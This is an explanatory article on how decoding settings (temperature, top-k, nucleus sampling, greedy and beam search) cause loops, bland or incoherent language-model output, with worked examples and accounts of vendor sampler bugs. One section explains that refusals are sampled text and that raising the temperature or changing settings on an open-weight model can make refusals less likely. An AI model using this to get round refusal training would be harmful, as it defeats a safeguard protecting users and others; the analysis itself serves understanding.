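# Decoding settings as a source of degenerate or unsafe language model output

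## How a model's scores become text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a 12-word German title that breaks into 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. To write a text, a program runs the model, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result.

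At each step, the model produces a long list of probabilities, and a procedure called decoding picks from that list. Whoever runs the model can change decoding settings, such as temperature, top-k and top-p, without altering the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Badly chosen settings can make a good model repeat one sentence endlessly or produce gibberish, and they can make some chat models refuse dangerous requests less reliably.

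### Logits and the softmax

For the opening "So long and thanks for", the illustrative model in Jurafsky and Martin gives the next token "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A model does not produce such numbers directly. Its network first computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score that can be any real number, and a function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

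$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes the results add up to one.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, so only the differences between logits matter. The formula also gives every token a probability above zero, however absurd the token would be in context.

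Suppose a model's vocabulary has just five tokens, A to E, with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 54.6, 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 85.8. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.64 for A, 0.23 for B, 0.09 for C, 0.03 for D and 0.01 for E. Real vocabularies are thousands of times larger and real logits are not evenly spaced, but this example is small enough for a reader to check everything below by hand.

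### Greedy decoding and beam search

The simplest rule is to take the likeliest token every time:

$$x_t = \arg\max_i \, p_i$$

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. In the toy case it picks A, and it will do so whenever the same context comes up, because the rule involves no randomness. It can miss the most probable text because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a two-token text with a probability of 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.19. Starting with B would have given 0.23 × 0.9, or about 0.21.

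Beam search tries to repair this by keeping several partial texts alive at once. With a beam width of 2 it holds on to both A and B, extends each by every possible token, scores all the results and again keeps the best two. In the example it finds the better text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual score for a text $y$ of length $|y|$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}), \qquad \alpha \in [0.6, 1.0]$$

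The sum of logarithms replaces the product of the probabilities. The factor in front corrects for length. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number below one, so an uncorrected score favours short texts.

Beam search, a more thorough search for probable text, works well for translation and speech recognition, where the input largely determines the output, but badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and decoded with a beam width of 32. The continuation soon became the name of a Mexican university, repeated over and over. At widths of 64 and above, the model stopped right after the prompt and wrote nothing. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational and creative systems had largely given up beam search by 2026.

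### Random sampling

The alternative is to draw the next token at random, giving each token exactly the chance that the model assigns to it:

$$x_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Aboulalaâ compares drawing a token to throwing a dart at a line of length one. Each token has a piece of the line as long as its probability. The dart is equally likely to land at any point, and the piece it hits is the next token. In the toy case, A covers 0 to 0.64, B covers 0.64 to 0.87, C covers 0.87 to 0.96, and D and E cover the rest, so a dart that lands at 0.9 gives C.

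Pure sampling hardly ever reproduces the greedy text. Even if A kept its probability of 0.64 at every step, a run of ten As would turn up only about once in 92 tries. This variety is welcome, but sampling can also draw from the tail, the many tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold noticeable probability. The tail is partly a product of training. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Spreading a little probability over nearly every token therefore avoids very large penalties. Aboulalaâ puts the tail at a few per cent, say 3, and calculates that a text of 500 tokens is then practically certain to include at least one implausible token. The expected number on the same assumption is 15.

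### Temperature

Temperature changes how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The program divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Other temperatures change the odds between tokens but never their ranking. The odds of token $i$ over token $j$ are $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. A's logit is one higher than B's, so the odds of A over B are 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, 7.4 to 1 at 0.5, and only 1.6 to 1 at 2.

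| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.865 | 0.636 | 0.429 |
| B | 3 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.260 |
| C | 2 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| D | 1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.096 |
| E | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.058 |
| Kept by top-k = 2 | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Kept by nucleus, p = 0.9 | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The same dart at 0.9 now lands on B when the temperature is 0.5, on C when it is 1 and on D when it is 2. As $T$ approaches 0, A's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. This is why people usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0, although the formula is undefined there. As $T$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the five tokens approaches 0.2.

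Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens less likely but doesn't rule them out, and raising it makes them more likely. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes token E five times as likely. The effect is much more serious when tens of thousands of tokens are in the same position as E, so practitioners usually combine temperature with truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before one is drawn.

### Top-k and nucleus sampling

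Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what is left. With $V_k$ for the set of tokens it keeps,

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V_k} p_j} \quad \text{if } i \in V_k, \qquad p'_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

With $k = 2$ and temperature 1, only A and B remain, and their probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) made early use of the method in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, sampling each word of their 150-word stories from the 10 most likely candidates. They found this much more effective than beam search, which tended to produce short sentences and stock phrases.

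Top-k uses the same $k$ at every step, even though the shape of the distribution changes from one token to the next. After "The capital of France is" there is one sensible continuation, so a $k$ of 40 also keeps 39 poor ones. After "The story begins with" there may be hundreds of good continuations, most of which the same $k$ excludes. Holtzman and colleagues add that rescaling makes the first case worse, since it raises the probability of every unsuitable candidate that is kept. In the toy case, top-k = 2 always keeps two tokens, whether the ones it drops hold 2 per cent of the probability (at temperature 0.5) or 31 per cent (at temperature 2).

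Their remedy was nucleus sampling, or top-p. It fixes the amount of probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. The nucleus $V^{(p)}$ is the smallest set of tokens such that

$$\sum_{i \in V^{(p)}} p_i \ge p,$$

and the program rescales the probabilities within it just as top-k does. Take $p = 0.9$ at temperature 1. A and B together reach 0.87, which is not enough, so the nucleus takes in C as well and stops at 0.96. After rescaling, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 two tokens suffice, and at temperature 2 it takes four.

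Those counts depend on the order of operations. According to Aboulalaâ, the usual order is temperature, then top-k, then top-p. Truncating before applying a temperature of 2 would keep three tokens instead of four. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a very small $k$ or $p$ makes the output close to greedy, while a very large one can bring back degenerate text. In the toy case at temperature 1, a $p$ of 0.6 already leaves only A, so decoding is greedy even if the user did not intend it.

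Other settings act on the same scores. Min-p discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, and repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

### Why one bad token can spoil the rest

Each token joins the input for the next step, and ordinary sampling never deletes it later. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, "the" has a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for" and 0.77 once "all" is added. A sensible choice makes further sensible choices more likely, but a strange one shifts the probabilities towards whatever might follow it.

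Training leaves the model poorly prepared to continue from its own mistakes. In a practice called teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct preceding text during training, even when its own prediction was wrong. The training data therefore contain few passages that continue from the kind of mistake sampling produces. Fan and colleagues said they avoided unrestricted sampling because a very unlikely word puts the model in a context unlike any in its training data.

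Perplexity puts a number on how improbable a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = P(x_1, \dots, x_n)^{-1/n} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, as improbable as picks from ten equally likely options. If the toy distribution at temperature 1 held at every step, the greedy text, which is all As, would have a perplexity of 1.6. Under the same assumption, a long random sample would have a perplexity of about 2.7, and a text of only Es would have one of 86.

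Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models on a fixed human text, where lower is better, though the comparison is only fair between models that split text into tokens in the same way. To judge decoding settings, they hold the model fixed and vary the text, and a lower perplexity is no longer better. Holtzman and colleagues generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and compared their perplexity with that of human text, which was 12.4. Perplexity was 1.5 for greedy decoding, about the same for beam search, 6.9 for top-k with $k = 40$, 13.1 for nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$, and 22.7 for pure sampling.

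If the model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, its random samples would be, on average, as improbable as human writing. Under pure sampling, they were considerably more improbable. Either the tail of the distribution held too much probability to begin with, or early oddities led to later ones, and we cannot tell which from this figure alone. The good match for nucleus sampling also calls for caution, because $p$ can be tuned and top-k came nearly as close, at 13.8, when $k$ was 640. The same researchers report problems with coherence at that setting, so text can have a human level of perplexity and still make no sense. GPT-2 Large is also a small model from 2019 without chat training, so the exact numbers will not carry over to current systems.

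### Loops, blandness and incoherence

Degeneration is output that goes wrong because of how a program decoded it. It takes three main forms. A loop is text that the model gets stuck repeating, like the name of the Mexican university above. Bland text is grammatical and on topic but too generic to carry much information. Incoherent text stops following from what came before, or stops being language. In one of the pure samples that Holtzman and colleagues print, a report about stranded whales turns to the migration of the "umidauda", a nonexistent animal that is apparently a bird.

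Loops and blandness tend to come from choosing the most likely tokens too often, and incoherence from choosing unlikely ones too often. Changing the settings to reduce one fault may therefore cause another. A first check for the source of a fault is to change the settings while keeping the weights fixed. If the fault disappears, the weights alone did not cause it.

### A refusal is sampled text too

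A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. A chat model writes its own refusals token by token, from the same kind of distribution as any other reply, rather than through a rule that the software enforces. Some hosted services also put separate filters around a model. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of how a model learns to refuse. In the last stage of training, developers show the model a request for help with embezzling money and two possible replies. One is a refusal that describes embezzlement as a felony; the other begins with advice on fake expense reports. People have marked the refusal as preferred, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

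This kind of training can only make a refusal more likely, because the softmax still gives the harmful reply some probability. Suppose only A opens a refusal in the toy case. The chance of a refusing start would then be 0.86 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.43 at temperature 2. A well-trained model should put far more weight on refusal than these invented logits do, and whether real models lose refusals in this way needs to be tested. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee a refusal either, because if the most likely first token opens a compliant answer, greedy decoding will choose it every time. The opening then becomes part of the input, so a reply that starts with advice is likely to continue with advice.

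### Who controls the settings

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever runs it also runs the decoding program, and can set temperature, truncation and penalties to any value or replace the sampler. The developer can recommend settings but cannot enforce them.

The company that hosts a model decides which decoding settings customers can change, and hosts have recently allowed fewer changes. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) state that Claude Opus 4.1 does not accept temperature and top-p in the same request. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a GPT-5-mini error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 now ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. An error message makes the restriction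 plain, but when the setting is ignored, a customer who asks for temperature 0 and gets an ordinary reply may wrongly conclude that the model decoded greedily.

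## Checking which settings are in force and whether the sampler works

The settings in force can differ from the ones someone chose, for example when the host ignores a temperature of 0. The values can come from the request, a file that ships with the weights, the serving software's defaults, or a program between the customer and the model. Anyone who wants to change a setting should first check its current value.

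### From the developer's advice to a log

The developer's documentation is the place to start. For example, the README for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in early 2025, recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95, and a top-k between 20 and 40. Many of the model's users ran into endless output, and the README warns that greedy decoding can lead to "endless repetitions".

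The next thing to check is the configuration file, generation_config.json, which developers often ship with the weights. Qwen's sets a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a repetition penalty of 1.0, which leaves all scores unchanged. These values match the README, but they apply only if the serving software reads the file and the request doesn't override them.

The user therefore also has to find out what the serving software does when a request omits a setting. According to Unsloth's *QwQ-32B*, a guide from a company that publishes its own versions of open-weight models, the program llama.cpp applied a min-p of 0.1 by default. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, this default removes every token with a probability below 0.06. Qwen's file contains no min-p value, so a user could copy all four of its numbers correctly and still be running llama.cpp's default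 min-p. Unsloth advises setting min-p to 0, although it doesn't report testing the default in isolation. Defaults also change between versions of a program, so the documentation has to match the version in use.

The last step is to log the settings with every reply. A useful entry contains every sampler value in effect, including defaults, along with the order of the samplers, the random seed, the software version, the exact text the model received and the name of the model that produced the reply. That name can differ from the one in the request. On 8 October 2026, Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash and began routing its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores temperature. An application that had set the temperature to 0.2 would have run at 1.0 with no error message.

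### How the recommendations compare

Google, like Qwen, warns against low temperatures, but it recommends a different value. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models. The guide says that Google optimised the models' reasoning for this value and that lower temperatures may cause looping or weaker performance, particularly on complex mathematics. The table's values for Gemini 3.6 Flash come from Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

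| Model | Developer's values | If a request names other values |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 to 40, no repetition penalty | They take effect; greedy decoding may repeat endlessly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Temperature 1.0 | They take effect; a lower temperature may cause loops |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64, penalties 0 | No effect for temperature, top-p and top-k; an error for penalties |
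| Claude Opus 5 | Defaults only | An error |
| GPT-6 Astra | Defaults only | An error |

A temperature of 0.6 follows Qwen's advice for QwQ-32B but goes against Google's for Gemini 3. Copying a value from one model family to another is therefore risky, even when both models reason before they answer. Both pieces of advice give users a starting point, but neither includes measurements of how much worse another value would be.

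### Hosted models that no longer accept settings

Users can no longer choose the decoding settings for many hosted models. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three, and Google has announced that future generations will return an error. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the guide to a model from September 2026, still tells customers to remove the settings. A program that still sends a temperature may well fail with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on 13 October 2026.

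Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has returned an error for any sampling setting other than the default. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four breaking changes since Opus 5, none of which restores the sampling settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must leave out temperature and top-p unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Customers can therefore set them on GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna only by turning reasoning off, and can't set them on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't offer "none".

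Google gives the most specific reason, saying that it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through prompting, and notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. OpenAI only lists the settings as unsupported. None of the substitutes fully replaces the settings. Google suggests that customers who want more predictable output write explicit rules into the system instruction. Such rules can make one token much likelier than the rest, but the program still draws at random from the resulting distribution. Anthropic offers an effort setting, but this controls how much the model thinks before it answers, so lowering it does not imitate a low temperature.

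Programs between the customer and the model may drop a setting or send one that the model doesn't accept. OpenRouter ignores a custom temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic itself would reject it. It does the same for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. LiteLLM, a gateway program, adjusts requests for OpenAI's reasoning models, but its older versions recognised only names beginning with "gpt-5". They therefore passed temperature on to GPT-6 Astra unchanged, and OpenAI rejected the requests. The code editor Cursor also kept sending a temperature to a model that no longer took one, as a member of its staff acknowledged in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

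One company's interfaces can differ in which settings they let users change. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, Manuel_Cojulun reported that Google's web workbench had locked the model's temperature, while the API still let developers change it. A reply in the thread confirmed that the lock was deliberate. Someone who tests a prompt in the workbench and then deploys it through the API should therefore compare the settings in both.

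### Two faults in Claude's sampling

Correct settings help only if the sampler applies them correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and did not involve sampling. The other two changed which tokens Claude wrote, and both arose on TPUs, the Google chips that run part of Anthropic's service.

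On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and an optimisation meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some who asked for code got obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its pre-release checks.

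No temperature or truncation setting would have protected a user against this. Suppose a fault raises E's logit from 0 to 5 in the five-token example. E now has a probability of 0.64, the same as A had before. Top-k and nucleus sampling both keep it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises E's probability to 0.86, and greedy decoding picks E every time. A user who sees stray characters and lowers the temperature could make the output worse.

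The other fault removed the right token instead of promoting a wrong one, and it had a longer history. Anthropic uses nucleus sampling, typically with $p$ at 0.99 or 0.999, so the program has to find the most likely tokens at every step. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips, which makes sorting them slow. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster operation that may make mistakes among the least likely tokens, where they should hardly matter.

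In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU program sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. It added a workaround and later traced the problem to numerical precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could identify different ones. For example, if two tokens had probabilities of 0.3010 and 0.3005, they would round to the same number in the 16-bit format, but the first would be higher in 32 bits.

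Anthropic rewrote its sampling code to remove this mismatch and deployed the new version on 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem contains both dates). The company also removed the December workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a separate compiler fault. Approximate top-k returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) and model configurations, and could drop the most likely token.

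If a program drops A from the toy distribution at temperature 1, B's probability rises from 0.23 to 0.64. A reader won't notice the error when many continuations are acceptable, but after "The capital of France is" the sampler will produce a wrong answer.

Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it could also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. As a permanent fix, it switched to exact top-k and moved some other operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of speed. The corrected sampler may treat tokens near the top-p threshold slightly differently, and Anthropic advises that users may, in rare cases, benefit from retuning top-p. A sampler fix can therefore be a reason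 to repeat tests that a setting has already passed.

### Why Anthropic took so long to find them

The routing fault caused users to start complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual ones. Users were already complaining when the sampling faults began. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect a rise in complaints with a particular software change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

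Anthropic's ordinary tests missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that marks only the final answer can therefore give a good score to a model whose sampler is broken. The compiler fault was especially hard to catch because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The result also depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

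Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows why it is risky to rely on early announcements. On 9 September, Anthropic described the routing and compiler faults as resolved. Three days later, it reported that the compiler fault had also affected Opus 3. The 9 September entry did not mention the fault with the stray characters. Anthropic also did not publish the share of requests that either sampling fault affected, so outsiders can't judge how common the damage was.

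### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

OpenAI had a shorter and more visible failure on 20 February 2024. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* describes a reply that began using invented words and then repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping. Incoherence and a loop in one reply look very much like degeneration, and ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reported that some users blamed the temperature. They couldn't see or change that setting in the web version of ChatGPT.

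According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the cause was a bug introduced by an optimisation. It made inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on a graphics chip, produce incorrect results on certain configurations of chips. The model then chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens. This short account doesn't show whether the error arose in the logits or in the draw itself. OpenAI opened its investigation at 11:40 pm, reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and declared ChatGPT normal at 7:14 the next morning. Anthropic's faults lasted for days or weeks, probably in large part because most of the affected text still made sense.

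### Telling a bad setting from another fault

The users who suspected the temperature had no way to test their guess, but someone who runs an open-weight model can do so by changing one thing at a time and keeping everything else as logged.

A single bad reply is weak evidence. In a discussion of QwQ-32B's recommended values, one user blamed them for messy output and stray tokens, then withdrew the claim because it was based on one run. Rare faults take many runs to detect. If a fault randomly affects one request in a hundred, 100 trials will miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and it takes roughly 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The trials should also run under normal load, because a fault that depends on batch size, as Anthropic's did, might never appear when a tester sends one request at a time.

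The easiest change to try is returning to the developer's recommended settings. If the problem then disappears over many runs, the old settings probably caused it, but a change of settings can also hide a software fault, as Anthropic's workaround for temperature 0 did for eight months. If the problem persists, the next thing to check is the template.

A chat template is the pattern of markers that software puts around each message to show the model who is speaking. An operator can check it by printing the exact text that reaches the model and comparing it with the developer's example. QwQ-32B's template ends with a marker that opens the model's reasoning, and Unsloth found reports that some programs failed to display the reasoning correctly as a result. Unsloth's fix was to remove the marker from the template, which leaves the model to write it, and the model may not always do so. Hosted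 models can produce similar errors even when the sampler works correctly. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 sometimes shows internal tags or writes a tool call as plain text when its thinking is switched off.

Many people use quantised versions of open-weight models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Running the same prompt and settings on the full-precision model tests whether the lower precision is causing a fault. Unsloth asked a 4-bit version of QwQ-32B to write a simple game in Python. The model produced a game that ran when llama.cpp's samplers were in a new order, but some looping and faulty code when they were in the default order with the same values. The full-precision model also failed with the default order, so low precision could not have been the only cause.

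This is a sensible way to narrow down a fault, but there is little evidence for the new order itself. Unsloth's guide contains one working game, generated from a single prompt with a fixed random seed. The test also applied an ordinary repetition penalty of 1.1, which appears in neither of the two orders that Unsloth lists. It is therefore unclear whether the new order made the difference directly or by changing how the penalty worked.

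Checking the sampler itself requires access to the logits. The tester saves them for one fixed context, calculates the expected probabilities separately, and has the sampler draw the next token many times. Calculating the probabilities on a CPU is useful because the operation that failed on Anthropic's TPUs returned correct results on CPUs. In the toy case at temperature 1 with $p = 0.9$, 10,000 draws should contain about 6,650 As, usually within 95 either way, and no D or E. At temperature 0, every draw should be A. The temperature 0 check is quick, and over enough runs it should catch a sampler that sometimes drops the most likely token, as Anthropic's did in December 2024. It can't catch a fault that has already corrupted the logits, so the tester also has to compare the logits with those from another machine or serving program.

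Customers of hosted models can check less. When GPT-6 models reason, OpenAI doesn't let customers set the temperature or see token probabilities, so they can't compare the sampled tokens with their probabilities. To test whether a host applies temperature, a customer can send one prompt many times at a low value and many times at a high one. Equal variety at both suggests that the host ignores the setting. A few differences at temperature 0 don't suggest this, since even a host that applies the setting may not return identical text. Running the same prompts on the same model through another provider helps reveal other faults. Neither of Anthropic's sampling faults affected third-party platforms, so in late August 2025 a customer who compared Anthropic's own API with Amazon's service could have noticed that only Anthropic's API was putting Thai characters into English answers.

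## Choosing a low temperature or greedy decoding: loops and bland text

People often set the temperature to 0 because they want the model's best answer without surprises. This works well for many questions with one right answer, but a story or essay written using only the most likely tokens tends to be repetitive or have little content.

### Why the most probable text is unusual

In the five-token example at temperature 1, the most probable ten-token text is ten As, with a probability of about 1.1 per cent. A text with six As, two Bs, one C and one D is closer to the average mix. Each ordering of those tokens has a probability of only about 1 in 100,000, but there are 2,520 possible orderings, with a combined probability of 2.5 per cent. Random sampling is therefore more than twice as likely to produce some text with that mix as to produce ten As.

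Human writing isn't the most probable text either. Holtzman and colleagues considered whether beam search was missing better text with an even higher probability, but found that GPT-2 gave human text a much lower probability per token than beam search's output. A more thorough search would therefore move further from human writing. People seldom write many predictable words in a row before choosing one that is less likely and more informative.

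The researchers connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that people avoid stating the obvious. Readers learn almost nothing from a sentence if they could have predicted every word. This explanation is a conjecture, and the measurements don't depend on it. The researchers infer from it that larger models with the same training objective are unlikely to solve the problem. Many chat models now loop very little, but they are a poor test of that prediction because their developers changed the training as well as the size.

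### Loops in GPT-2

The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. The researchers gave the model the first 1 to 40 tokens of web documents it had not seen in training, and it generated text until it ended the document or reached 200 tokens. They collected 5,000 passages for each decoding method and called a passage repetitive if a phrase of at least two tokens occurred three or more times at its end.

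| Text | Ends in repetition | Perplexity | Average probability of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 | 0.08 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| Top-k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.29 |
| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.10 |

The last column is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, calculated as one divided by the perplexity. Under greedy decoding, the model assigned its own tokens an average probability of two in three, compared with about one in twelve for human-written tokens. Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop. GPT-2 also assigned a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred, so greedy decoding was unlikely to leave a loop.

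Much of beam search's apparent advantage over greedy decoding came from producing shorter passages, which left less room for repetition. As the researchers widened the beam, the passages became shorter, while the number of distinct three-token sequences stayed extremely low. In one printed example, beam search continued a report about stranded whales by stating four times in two sentences that their number had risen by more than 50 per cent.

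The row for top-k with a temperature of 0.7 matters most in practice, because many people used that combination at the time. With the same $k$ at temperature 1, 0.78 per cent of passages ended in repetition, so the lower temperature made loops about eleven times as common. Repetition also rose steeply without truncation once the temperature fell below 0.9.

The repetition rule misses loops that ended before the passage did and loops that would have begun after 200 tokens. Longer texts would probably have looped more often.

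### Why a narrow beam works in translation

Beam search worked well for translation for years, even though the most probable text is often poor. Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne showed in 2019 that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of sentences. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) attributes beam search's success to narrow beams missing the most probable outputs.

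Suppose a translation model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending its output immediately. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.0008, so an exact search picks the empty text. A beam search of width 5 will normally drop the empty text at the first step, when five other tokens are more probable than the end marker.

Meister and colleagues put this in terms of surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, $u_t = -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. They prove that beam search solves a different problem from finding the most probable text. It maximises the log-probability minus a heavily weighted penalty. For greedy decoding, which is a beam of width 1, the penalty is

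$$R(y) = \sum_t \left(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\right)^2$$

The term in brackets is zero whenever the chosen token is the most likely one at that step. It is large when a text includes a very improbable token that makes the text as a whole more probable, as the empty translation does. As the weight on the penalty grows, the best text under this objective becomes the one that greedy decoding produces. A similar formula covers wider beams.

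The researchers link the penalty to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. For example, the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" marks the start of the clause before its content arrives. They measured quality on 1,000 sentences from a translation test using BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one. Ordinary beam search scored 36.4 at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. With penalties for uneven surprisal, the score at width 500 stayed close to 36.

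Evenness alone doesn't make a text good, since a loop also spreads its information very evenly, with almost none in any token. The hypothesis is about choosing between sentences with the same content. In translation, the source sentence largely fixes the content, so the probable candidates all have roughly the same meaning. The opening of a story fixes very little, so a search for probable text can settle on a continuation with no content.

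The choice of temperature should therefore depend on how far the input determines the output. The input determines much of a translation or summary, little of a story, and something in between for a conversation with a practical goal. Many questions to a chat model have a single right answer, such as the date on an invoice, so the variety that a low temperature removes has no value there. Loops can still occur when there is a single right answer, however. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe documents into structured text, discusses degeneration as a problem in that task too and cautions against treating it solely as a decoding failure.

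### Measuring blandness

Text without loops can still be bland. Blandness is harder to detect than a loop because each reply may look good on its own, and the sameness shows only when someone compares many replies.

Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of a set of generated texts overlaps by computing a BLEU score for each text with all the others as references. A higher score means less variety. In the GPT-2 study, human text scored 0.31, greedy decoding 0.50, and top-k with a temperature of 0.7 scored 0.44. The study also measured the Zipf coefficient, which describes how steeply word use falls from the most common words to the rarest. A higher coefficient means heavier reliance on common words. It was 0.93 for human text and 1.00 for greedy decoding. Beam search scored 0.94, almost the same as human text, although its overall word frequencies were clearly different, so a near-human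 coefficient does not rule out very poor text.

Neither measure detects replies that express the same idea in different words. Many recent studies therefore use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

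In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, neither of which is low. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to one request was above 0.8. Randomly paired replies to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

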